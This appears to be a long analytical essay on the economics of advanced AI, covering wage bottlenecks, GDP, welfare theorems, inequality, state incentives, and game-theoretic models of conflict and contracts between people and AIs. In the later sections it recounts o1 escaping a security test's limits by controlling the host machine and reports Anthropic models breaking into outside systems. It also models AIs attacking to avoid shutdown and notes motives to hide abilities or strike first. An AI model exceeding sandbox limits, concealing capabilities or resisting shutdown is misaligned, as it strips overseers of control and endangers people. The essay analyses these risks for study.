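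The gap in pay comes from the difficulty of changing occupations. In Baumol's model workers move freely and earn the same wage everywhere, and Korinek and colleagues also expect a single wage in the long run. Even before then, the electricians' gains depend on their model leaving out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. The model also assumes that investors supply only limited extra capital when returns rise. If they supplied much less, the average wage could fall.

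The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic sells the kind of AI it describes. The company has an interest in people believing that its products will be powerful, and perhaps also that many workers will gain. Some of the model's inputs come from Anthropic's data on how people use its AI, Claude, which also assisted with the research and writing. The paper states that its views do not necessarily represent Anthropic's, calls the scenarios illustrations rather than predictions, and gives them no probabilities. Charles Jones is an author of both this paper and Jones and Tonetti's, so this one does not independently confirm their approach.

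### When buyers insist on a person

Both conclusions hold only if there is some work that AI cannot improve, and by definition AGI leaves no such work. If robots can cut hair as well as barbers do, hairdressing joins the fast-improving sector. Haircuts then no longer hold back growth, and a barber can't charge much more than a robot haircut costs. Likewise, firms in Restrepo's model eventually automate every bottleneck.

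Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, and playing professional sports. A good enough robot could do the wiring, and the building's owner would probably not mind. Spectators might not watch robots play football, however well they played. The patient's family might or might not accept a robot. After AGI, Baumol effects could therefore protect only work that buyers insist on having a person do.

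Some buyers do, as the art print experiment by Imas and colleagues showed. Baumol noted that parents judge a school partly by its class sizes, so they are in effect asking for more of a teacher's time. A critic would not admire a quintet that saved labor by playing a half-hour piece in fifteen minutes.

Baumol's own examples also show what can happen when such services become expensive. Hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes were already luxuries by 1967. Large houses that needed many servants had almost disappeared, because their running costs put off even the wealthy. He expected amateurs to take over some crafts and performances. He also described the mass media as a close substitute for live performance, and most people now hear far more recorded music than live. The falling relative output in Nordhaus's slow industries also suggests that buyers turn away from things that become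 relatively expensive.

None of this evidence shows how people would behave if machines offered every service cheaply and well. In the past, people gave up servants and tailors partly because wages had risen. After AGI, human work might be cheap because people would have few other jobs, and buyers might then want more of it. Buyers could also choose between a person and a machine that did the job equally well, which earlier buyers of furniture or clothing could rarely do.

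The number of jobs also depends on how many customers each worker serves. Concerts and professional sports are probably the safest cases, but a few performers can entertain thousands of people, and many more through a screen. Care, teaching and therapy need far more workers per customer. But if each hour of care serves one person, people can sell an average of ten hours a week only if they also buy an average of ten. Many might prefer to spend that time in other ways, which is close to Trammell's point about concerts.

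Demand for human work also depends on who owns the AI. If 1 percent of the population owned all of it and everyone else depended on working for them, each owner would have to employ 99 people. If ownership were widespread, far more people could afford human services, but they would also depend less on wages. Buyers who want a person must also be able to tell that they are getting one, which is easier at a barber's than in online therapy.

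The preference for human work will probably keep some people in paid jobs after AGI, but the evidence does not show that it would give most people a good living.

### What GDP leaves out

In his post about economics training, Byrnes argues that technology could transform the world beyond recognition every month without GDP growing very fast. If a new technology is cheap and regulation keeps the rest of the economy expensive, the technology may add little to GDP no matter how much it changes people's lives.

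This is possible because statisticians calculate real GDP by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. If software makes up 2 percent of spending, a 50 percent increase in software output adds about 1 percent to GDP. As software becomes cheaper, its share may shrink, and the same percentage increase then adds less.

GDP also leaves out most things that people do for themselves. Suppose a woman writes her will with a free AI program instead of paying a lawyer $500. If the lawyer finds no other client, GDP falls by $500, even though her will is just as good. For this reason, Korinek and colleagues omit the use of AI at home, so their scenarios may understate its benefits.

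A reader who replied to Byrnes agreed that GDP misses unpaid housework and free resources like Wikipedia, and that it can underestimate new technology. But they argued that AGI would have to transform many industries to transform the world, and that this would show up in real GDP. The reply is convincing for AI that builds houses, treats patients and runs factories. Byrnes's point is stronger where AI's products are free or where the law keeps AI out of large industries. Slow GDP growth would therefore be weak evidence that AI had changed little, though growth of 15 percent a year would be strong evidence that it had changed a great deal.

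A cheap product's low weight in GDP is sometimes appropriate. If people already have more software than they can use, doubling the amount does little for them. But we cannot tell from GDP alone whether this is the case or whether AI has greatly improved people's lives at almost no cost.

### Slow growth and danger

Weak links may keep economic growth modest, but that is not a reason to stop worrying about AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to make an economy much richer, but it may only have to break one to do great damage. The space shuttle Challenger was among the most advanced machines ever built, yet the failure of a rubber seal destroyed it in 1986.

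Jones gives the example of an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent, but the same skill could be enough for a criminal to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

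## The welfare theorems: who owns the AI and who can judge a trade

Growth does not automatically make everyone richer, whether it is slow or sudden. People who expect AI to benefit nearly everyone often rely on the claims that free markets will spread the gains and that a voluntary trade leaves both sides better off. The two welfare theorems are the closest economists have come to proving these claims.

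### What the two theorems prove

Under the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, prices have settled at levels where people buy and sell as much as they want and nothing runs short. The theorem requires that no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices, that everything people care about has a market, including harms such as smoke, that people know what they are trading, and that they always want more of something.

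The proof works by contradiction. Suppose another outcome would help Adam without hurting anyone. What Adam gets in that outcome must cost more than he can afford, or he would have bought it already. What everyone else gets must cost at least as much as what they have now, because otherwise they could have bought it and had money left over for something extra. The new outcome therefore costs more in total than everything the economy now supplies. But competitive firms already produce the most valuable output they can at current prices, so the new outcome is impossible.

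This reasoning holds however little Adam can afford. Suppose Betty owns robots that bake 100 loaves a day, and Adam owns only his labor, which the robots have made useless. Betty keeps all 100 loaves and Adam gets none. This outcome is Pareto efficient because any loaf for Adam would have to come from Betty. Any other division that wastes no bread, such as 50 loaves each, would also be efficient.

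The second welfare theorem states that markets can reach any of these efficient outcomes if someone first transfers the right assets. A government that wanted 50 loaves for each person could give Adam half the robots and then leave the market alone. The theorem also requires that production not have large economies of scale and that the transfers not depend on what people do, since a tax on baking would discourage baking.

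Neither theorem shows that free markets will spread AI's gains. The claim about voluntary trade is sounder, but it compares trading only with not trading, and it covers only the people who make the trade. If Carol used to buy Adam's bread and now buys from Betty's robots, Carol and Betty both gain, but Adam loses his income through a deal he never agreed to.

### Markets in which some people do not survive

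Adam would starve in this example, but the standard theory rules this out by assumption. In 1954 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that a competitive equilibrium exists under general conditions. Proofs of this kind assume that everyone could survive without trading, on what they start with. Since nobody is forced to trade, anyone who could survive alone also survives in the market.

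Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, dropped this assumption. They pointed out that few people anywhere could live for long on their own, and that some people die for lack of food, heating or cheap medicine even in wealthy countries.

Their main example is a farming economy, illustrated here with simple numbers. Growing one meal a day takes one plot of land and one hour of daily work. Each person can work two hours a day and needs one meal a day to live. A village has 100 people and 150 plots, so it can grow 150 meals a day, more than enough for everyone. But 60 villagers own two and a half plots each, and the other 40 own none.

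The land needs only 150 hours of work and the villagers offer 200, so the wage falls to half a meal an hour, which is just enough to keep a landless worker alive. It cannot fall further, because the landless could not survive on less and the landowners alone can supply only 120 hours. The labor supply therefore jumps from too much to too little as the wage drops below half a meal. The usual proof needs everyone to be able to survive without trading so that such jumps don't occur.

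In Coles and Hammond's equilibrium, the wage stays at half a meal. Fifteen of the landless find work and live, and the other 25 starve. Each landowner eats 2.25 meals a day. The outcome is Pareto efficient because saving any of those who starve would take food from a landowner.

The table compares this outcome with some alternatives. Coles and Hammond did not consider robots, but the last row shows what their model implies if robots can do the farm work for almost nothing.

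| | Landless people who survive | Meals per original landowner |
|---|---|---|
| Free market | 15 of 40 | 2.25 |
| Food subsidy, funded by taxes on rent and wages | 15 of 40 | 2.25 |
| Equal land for everyone | All 40 | 1.5 |
| Two-thirds tax on rent, shared equally | All 40 | 1.83 |
| Free market with robots | None | 2.5 |

All five outcomes are efficient. The food subsidy achieves nothing because farmers raise their prices by the full amount of the subsidy, and the government taxes the extra money back to pay for it. This result depends on land and labor combining in fixed proportions. If those proportions could vary, a subsidy would have some effect.

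The people who starve could not save themselves by leaving together, because they would have no land to farm. The workers in Restrepo's no-AI zone could support themselves only because production in his model requires no land.

Coles and Hammond build on the work of the economist Amartya Sen. In Sen's account, famine strikes people who lose their entitlement to food, meaning that what they own or can sell no longer buys enough of it. This can happen even when food is plentiful. Coles and Hammond mention that Turgot, the French government's representative in the Limousin region, thought the famine of 1770 owed much to a lack of purchasing power rather than a shortage of grain. If AGI pushed wages below the cost of food, people who live by selling their labor would lose their entitlement in the same way.

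Coles and Hammond prove that equilibria are efficient even without the survival assumption, so the first welfare theorem does not need it. They also prove that an equilibrium still exists if the population is large and people's needs vary. But the theory then no longer guarantees that everyone survives. Since the deaths in their model do not come from monopoly or any other market failure, more competition would not prevent them.

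The model is static, but real famines develop over months as prices rise and people leave home in search of food. The model also omits charity, which Coles and Hammond doubt would be enough because each donor can leave the giving to others.

### Living on capital instead of wages

People without wages can still live on dividends, rent or a pension. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that full automation will make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but will probably still make most people vastly better off. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have an interest in this prediction because they run a company that works on automating labor. Their essay ends by recruiting engineers to bring this future about as soon as possible. Their argument does not depend on that interest, however.

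They expect most families to prosper because most already own something, such as a home or a retirement account, and even a small amount of capital could support its owner in a much richer world. They also expect governments to share more. Public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent today. They calculate that if GDP grew tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

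They compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on at least $5,700 a month. Humanity would be in the position of the citizens, with AI systems doing the work that migrants do in Qatar.

Qatar is evidence that a state can support its citizens generously from wealth that others produce, but not that private investments would do the same. Most of Qatar's welfare benefits are also limited to citizens. If a few countries receive most of the income from AI, people elsewhere could be excluded like Qatar's migrants and also lack the jobs those migrants have. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people with almost no capital might even starve, though they consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies.

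Ownership alone would give many Americans very little. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), the poorer half of households held 1.1 percent of these assets, including shares in private companies, in early 2026. If output grew tenfold, all of it went to shareholders, and everyone kept their present share, the poorer half would receive 11 percent of today's output, or about a fifth of today's average income per household. If output grew a hundredfold, they would receive more than twice today's average.

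The bottom 50 percent of households held $3.4 trillion in financial assets, including shares, savings and pensions, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). The richest 0.1 percent held almost four times as much, $13.3 trillion, in shares and mutual funds alone, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026).

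In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published at the end of 2025, Trammell and Patel add that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 percent owned no stock in 2022. No amount of growth would give these people any dividends. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would add much to the value of an ordinary house in Kansas City, because the house would not help make robots or computers and the very rich would not want it.

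### Would inequality keep growing?

Trammell and Patel's title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute heavily, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Capital such as hammers is of little use without workers, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose. Once robots can do the workers' part, this check on inequality disappears, and Piketty's account would become true.

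They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If nearly all income came from capital, the coefficient for income might rise to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

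Higher returns for the rich would widen the gap further. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private, and only large investors can buy into them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital was 8 percent in 2000 and has since risen to 19 percent.

This does not necessarily contradict Barnett and colleagues. Suppose one family invests $10,000 at 10 percent a year and another invests $1 million at 12 percent. After 50 years the first family has about $1.2 million and the second about $289 million. The poorer family is more than a hundred times richer, although the other family now has 246 times as much as it does, up from 100 times. But the poorer family gains only if it can reinvest its returns. If it has lost its wages and has to live on the $1,000 a year its savings earn, it never gets any richer.

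Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The economist Brian Albrecht disagrees. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that labor's share of income would fall to zero only in an extreme case, where either machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital keeps growing forever. For capital to keep growing, the return on new capital must always cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year because better models replace it, and savers want 3 percent, the return must stay at or above 33 percent.

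This is a good reason not to treat a labor share of zero as inevitable, but inequality could become very severe long before labor's share reached zero. Albrecht allows that capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent, and at that level it would already matter a great deal who owns the capital.

His other objection is that taxing capital hurts workers as long as production still needs them. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax. A 50 percent tax on capital income means an investment must earn 8 percent before tax, so nobody makes the investments that would have earned 5 or 6 percent. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of saving it.

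Under these assumptions, the long-run loss in wages exceeds the revenue from the tax, so giving workers all the revenue would not fully compensate them. But the objection weakens as wages become a smaller part of people's income, and someone who can no longer find work has no wage to lose. The best time for such a tax therefore depends on how far automation has gone.

Governments could also tax land and other natural resources, which owners cannot move abroad or stop producing. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of all income, too little for the tax to limit inequality. The tax could still prevent poverty. If output grew tenfold and resources kept their 5 percent share, taxing all of that income would raise enough to pay everyone about half of today's average income.

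In another reply, *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic debates about AI often depend on key assumptions that people do not state or even notice. One such assumption in this debate is that people will still own the capital when AI runs the economy.

### Would governments make the transfers?

The second welfare theorem shows that the right transfers would work, but not that anyone would have the power or the motive to make them. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become harder to tax, because fully automated factories can go anywhere, even to places without skilled workers. Faster growth would also make capital easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 percent a year, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight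 years. At 100 percent, this would take less than a year.

Governments may also lose their reasons to share. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states invest in people mainly because people pay taxes and can threaten a ruler's power by voting or revolting. States build schools partly because educated workers produce more. If AI produces nearly everything, that reason disappears, and governments can live on taxes from AI companies.

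They named it after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. They cite Norway as an exception. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, but Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil.

Similar incentives have led to very different results, which is a problem for the argument. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained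 extremely poor.

Drago and Laine attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt. They doubt that threat would protect people after AGI, because AI could detect plots and autonomous weapons could defeat an uprising. They therefore think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. They also acknowledge that an incentive does not determine what a society does.

Barnett and colleagues' best evidence against the argument is that rich countries already spend heavily on people who don't work, such as pensioners and disabled people. They also argue that the wealthy have limited political influence, since otherwise they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago. But all of this happened while governments and companies needed workers, and while most voters were workers who expected to grow old. It therefore doesn't show that democracies would keep supporting people who don't work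 if hardly anyone worked.

Trammell and Patel instead reply that people can have power because they can cause damage, even if nobody needs their work, and that societies could also deliberately preserve a wide distribution of power. They compare this deliberate effort to exercise, which used to be a byproduct of work and which many people now get at a gym. Redistribution might become easier in a democracy, because high taxes would no longer discourage people from working hard. Democracy could therefore survive full automation, but that depends on people protecting it before they lose their bargaining power as workers.

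Drago and Laine suggest checking whether the curse is taking hold by watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average developed country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to provide a share similar to oil's in those two countries, governments would depend much less on their citizens' earnings. This would be a warning sign but wouldn't prove that governments had stopped caring about their citizens, as Norway shows.

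### Who can judge a trade?

Even people who start with plenty of assets could lose them through voluntary trades. The welfare theorems measure benefit by people's own preferences and assume that people know what they are buying. An AI far more capable than its customers could talk them into bad investments or sell them something addictive without stealing or breaking a contract. If someone lost 3 percent of her remaining wealth in each of 100 trades, she would end up with less than 5 percent of what she started with.

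Persuasion can benefit the seller even if the buyer reasons perfectly. Suppose 30 of 100 houses for sale are sound and the other 70 have hidden damage. A buyer gains $10,000 from a sound house and loses $10,000 on a damaged one, so she buys only if a house is at least 50 percent likely to be sound. The seller designs an inspection that passes all 30 sound houses and also 30 of the damaged ones. The buyer knows this, but a house that passes is 50 percent likely to be sound, so she is willing to buy it. The seller sells 60 houses, and the buyer gains nothing on average. An accurate inspection would have led her to buy only the 30 sound houses and gain $10,000 on each.

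She is still no worse off on average than if she had not traded, so the claim about voluntary trade holds, but the seller gets all the gains. To make her lose by trading, the seller would have to deceive her or change what she wants.

AI may be able to change what people want. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh points out that online stores have long recommended products, but a chatbot can discuss whether to buy shoes or spend the money on a night out. In a survey of customers in the Asia-Pacific region, 74 percent said they used AI tools to find, track or learn about products. That figure shows how many people such a system could influence but doesn't measure how much it changes their decisions.

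If AI changes people's preferences, the first welfare theorem becomes much less reassuring. Suppose an AI persuades Adam to want a digital pet more than his house, and he trades the house for the pet. The trade is a gain by his new preferences but a large loss by his old ones. The theorem takes preferences as given, so it provides no basis for choosing between the two.

The natural reply is that people will have AI advisers too. Leigh describes how these could help with buying a house, which most people do perhaps once a decade, from someone who sells houses every day. An AI agent could read every document, compare thousands of offers and give the buyer the bargaining position of a professional. It could also have arranged an accurate inspection for the buyer in the example, who had only the seller's to go on. Advisers like this could make the rationality premise more realistic.

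However, an adviser has to know what its user wants. Leigh notes that people find it hard to describe complicated preferences, and that small errors can lead an agent to buy the wrong home or accept a low offer too early. A developer's good intentions are not always enough either. Leigh cites research by David Autor and colleagues on AI that diagnoses pneumonia. Missing a case is worse than a false alarm, so developers often penalize missed cases more heavily in training. Heavier penalties can produce worse decisions than training the AI to predict accurately and then accounting for the greater harm of missed cases, because they reward the AI less for learning useful information.

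The adviser must also be loyal, and a user who cannot judge a trade may not be able to judge an adviser either. Leigh expects benchmarks and reputations to help people choose, much as licenses help them choose a doctor. Price could be another obstacle. Trammell and Patel expect everyone to get the best investment advice their budget allows, which would leave poorer people with weaker advisers than the companies they deal with.

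Legal rules can sometimes protect people who can't outsmart the other side. In many countries, a child can cancel most contracts, and a family trust can pay its beneficiaries an income without letting them sell the assets. Similar rules could protect adults from AI that bargains much better than they do, but would also prevent some trades that would benefit those adults.

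## Trade or seizure: the assumption that property is protected

The theorems about trade and markets assume that property rights are enforced. A family trust protects its beneficiaries only while courts and police enforce its terms, and wages, dividends and land titles depend on the same enforcement. That enforcement might fail if AI systems could defeat people in a fight.

### A comparison the theorems leave out

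Results about gains from trade compare trading with not trading, rather than with seizing the other side's property. Suppose islanders earn $100 million a year from their land. A company run by AI systems could trade goods with them, gaining each side $10 million a year. But the company could also earn $500 million a year by covering the island with data centers. To do that, it could either rent the island or seize it and spend $50 million a year to hold it by force.

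| What the company does | Company's yearly gain | Islanders' yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the islanders alone | 0 | $100 million |
| Trades goods with them | $10 million | $110 million |
| Rents the island for $300 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| Seizes the island | $450 million | 0 |

Trading goods benefits both sides, as comparative advantage predicts, but the company gains far more by seizing the island. The company's interest in the land makes the islanders rich if it has to pay for the land and ruins them if it doesn't.

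*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues against the hope that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so much more to offer. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the first researchers to warn that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the sunlight if it left a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not send strangers $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

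People could trade for the sunlight only if they could turn it into something that a superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make from the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He compares such a trade to selling Arnault a cookie for $77, which works only if Arnault cannot get one more cheaply elsewhere. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people would have something valuable enough to offer, just as it did not guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, since the land could be worth more than its owners' labor.

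A reply on the forum LessWrong accepts these conclusions but explains them more precisely. Ricardo's model assumes that both parties own themselves and can refuse to trade. Horses never had that choice, so the theorem did not apply to them. If England had conquered Portugal, England's ruler would still have wanted to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but would also have decided whether the Portuguese gained anything. Byrnes complained of this gap in economics textbooks.

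The comparison with Arnault assumes that the sunlight already belongs to the superintelligence. Arnault does not give strangers $77, but he does not rob them of $77 either, because he would risk far more than he could gain. If Earth's sunlight is worth so little to a superintelligence, a small risk should deter it too. With even a one in a billion chance of losing everything, it would lose more on average than the sunlight is worth. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if seizure is almost perfectly safe or the prize is larger than the sunlight. The prize could be larger if people might otherwise switch the superintelligence off or build a rival.

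The argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence will keep wanting more energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to build such systems because persistent AI solves harder problems and earns more. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test, but the model found a way to control the computer running the test, started a new copy of the program and had it display the text. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

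Such incidents are good evidence that models can pursue an assigned task past the limits their developers intended, but weaker evidence that a future system would want unlimited resources for itself. Yudkowsky also points out that 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would power the bodies of eight billion people. A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly could easily spare that much, so his argument concerns one that does not care at all.

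### Economies without property rights

In "Equilibrium in the Jungle" (2007), Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein describe a society in which force replaces property, and anyone can take anything from a weaker person at no cost. Suppose three people compete for three houses. The strongest takes the house she likes best, the next strongest takes his favorite of the other two, and the weakest gets the last one.

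Like a competitive equilibrium, this outcome is Pareto efficient, because the weakest person could get a better house only at the expense of someone stronger. The weak get something in this model because each person can use only a limited amount. If the strongest person wanted all three houses, the other two would be homeless, and the outcome would still be efficient.

In the jungle, nothing is produced, and taking things uses up no resources. Jack Hirshleifer dropped both assumptions in his work on the "paradox of power" (1991). In a simple version of his model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Both sides' output goes into a common pool, and each side's share of the pool equals its share of the total fighting effort.

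Suppose people start with 40 units of resources and AIs with 60. In equilibrium, each side puts 25 units into fighting. The remaining 50 units produce 50 units of output, and each side gets 25. Both end up with less than they started with, but the poorer side has caught up. If people start with only 10 units and AIs with 90, people put everything into fighting and end up with about 22 units, while the AIs get 47. Paradoxically, the weaker side can gain from a struggle because it gives up less of its own output when it arms itself.

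This result assumes that a unit of fighting effort is equally effective on both sides. If the AIs' effort is 100 times as effective, people who start with 10 units end up with about 3, and the AIs get 84. Pessimists who ignore the resources used up by fighting may exaggerate the danger from a slightly stronger opponent, but that loss offers little protection from a vastly stronger one.

In the example with equal effectiveness, arming consumes half of all resources even if nobody attacks. A side that expects to arm this heavily every year might prefer one decisive war. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005) lists the costs of peace as one of four reasons why fully rational opponents might fight.

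### Why a deal exists and why it may fail

Wars destroy things, so both sides should be able to find a settlement that leaves them better off than fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions.

Suppose people and AIs dispute control of the whole economy, which has a value of 1. The AIs would win a conflict with probability 0.98, and fighting would cost each side 0.01. By fighting, the AIs can expect 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97, and people can expect 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. Both sides therefore prefer peace if people get between 0.01 and 0.03 and the AIs get the rest. Fearon's result gives people a reason to hope for survival, but not for a fair share, because their share depends on how well they would do in a war.

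Even this settlement can fail, because each side may have private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate it. An AI that could defeat people's defenses might be unable to prove it without revealing how, and people would then fix the weakness. Fearon's other main explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot commit to keeping it once circumstances change.

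Suppose people have a 0.5 chance of winning a conflict today but expect that chance to be 0.02 from next year on. They value each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 10 in total. If they fight now, they can expect 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49 a year, which is worth 4.9. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole economy this year, worth 1, and 0.03 in each later year, worth another 0.27. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.27 to them, so they fight.

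Both sides would prefer an equal split forever, which is worth 5 to each. But from next year on, the AIs could expect to get 0.97 a year by fighting, so they would have no reason to keep accepting 0.5. Nobody could force them to keep a promise to split equally, and people know this in advance. The same problem undermines a version of the Coase theorem applied to domestic politics.

AIs could buy peace if their power grew slowly, but not if it grew suddenly. Suppose people's odds of winning a fight fall only from 50 to 45 percent next year. The option to fight then is worth 4.4 next year, or 3.96 today. If the AIs also let people have nearly the whole economy this year, peace is worth up to 4.96, slightly more than fighting now.

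Powell (2006) finds that the same mechanism can cause several kinds of war: attacks on a rising power, attacks by whoever gains from striking first, and conflict over anything that affects future bargaining power. Conflict over data centers or weapons factories would be an example of the last kind, because a deal that gives AI systems control of them changes how well those systems could do in the next negotiation.

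The numbers also exclude any economic growth from peace. If peace with AIs made the economy 15 times as large from next year on, and people would lose that growth by fighting, even a 3 percent share would be worth more to them than fighting now. Such growth strengthens the case for peace, unless people could win and then build AI that is easier to control.

For people, fighting now might only mean shutting down AI systems or not building them. While the systems are weak, this would be much easier than a war, so the model supports caution about building them. An AI that expected people to reason this way would have a motive to hide its abilities or strike first.

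Governments could face the same problem with each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, because states would fear what a rival could do once it had it. They would attack only if they saw the change coming and believed that an attack would stop it.

### Contracts with AI systems

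In 2026 the law still treats AI systems as property. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain that AI systems have neither legal rights nor legal duties, however capable they are. Owners can copy, alter or delete them, and the law protects the owners against anyone who interferes. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think this arrangement makes catastrophe more likely. In AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib said that how very capable AIs treat people will depend to a significant extent on how people treat them. An owner wants to shut down or retrain an AI that pursues the wrong goals, and an AI that cares about those goals wants to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game with these payoffs:

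| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People leave AIs alone** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Anything that permanently deprives the other side of power, including shutdown, counts as an attack. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein chose it partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict to escape, and they grant that the real situation might be less hostile.

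A treaty not to attack would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to punish a successful attacker. Legal penalties would also not deter AIs that already expected people to delete them.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would make people safe. AIs would accept working for people only if the right left them with more than 1,000, their payoff from a mutual fight. People would grant the right only if they kept more than 3,000, their payoff from leaving the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack yields 5,000, people can give the AIs 1,500 and keep 3,500, which meets both conditions. But if it yields 3,999, no split meets both conditions, even though attacking is still each side's best choice.

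Their solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might invent a vaccine, for example, in return for computing power that it could use as it liked. If both parties keep their word, each gains 3. Without courts, a party that takes what it wants and gives nothing in return gets 5, and the other gets 0, so neither would risk trading. If a court makes the cheater pay compensation, cheating yields only 2, and both parties do better by keeping the contract.

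People and AIs can trade repeatedly, so even a gain of 3 per trade can eventually exceed the 5,000 from a successful attack. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, and each further trade adds to the advantage of peace.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting. They say including it would generally only increase the number of trades required. But if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, so no number of trades is enough to make peace the better choice. Peace is better only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. An AI that trades every day could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer peace, but one that trades every month could discount it by only about 0.7 percent a year.

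Trust is also a problem, because a side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing, whereas fighting back would yield 1,000. Mutual attack is therefore still an equilibrium, even if peace would be better for both sides. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side will choose it only if it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to attack. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83 percent.

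The most important assumption is that people will continue to have something to sell. In the model, the payoff from a successful attack stays at 5,000, but an AI that had seized the whole economy could go on producing, losing only what people would have contributed. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people's contribution becomes worthless. They rely on Smith's argument that AI short of compute might still hire people, and they agree that AI short of energy would gain by taking over power plants and letting people starve. They also exclude AI that could reliably overpower humanity, since it might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them.

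There is evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade discourages violence, but in these cases neither side could cheaply replace everything the other did.

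### Would AIs fear being next?

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi proposes that advanced AIs should earn wages and own property. He thinks that property rights could protect people even in a future where their work is worthless and they live entirely on rents and dividends. Assadi works for Mechanize, the company that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run, so he has an interest in AI development continuing.

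Assadi asks why the other 49 states do not seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of private and state wealth. They could amend the Constitution to remove Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. Americans' concern for Alaskans is part of the explanation, but he thinks the main reason is that everyone else would fear being next. People who expect to lose their property work and invest less, so even the winners would have less to buy. He expects AIs that own property to reason the same way about seizing what people own.

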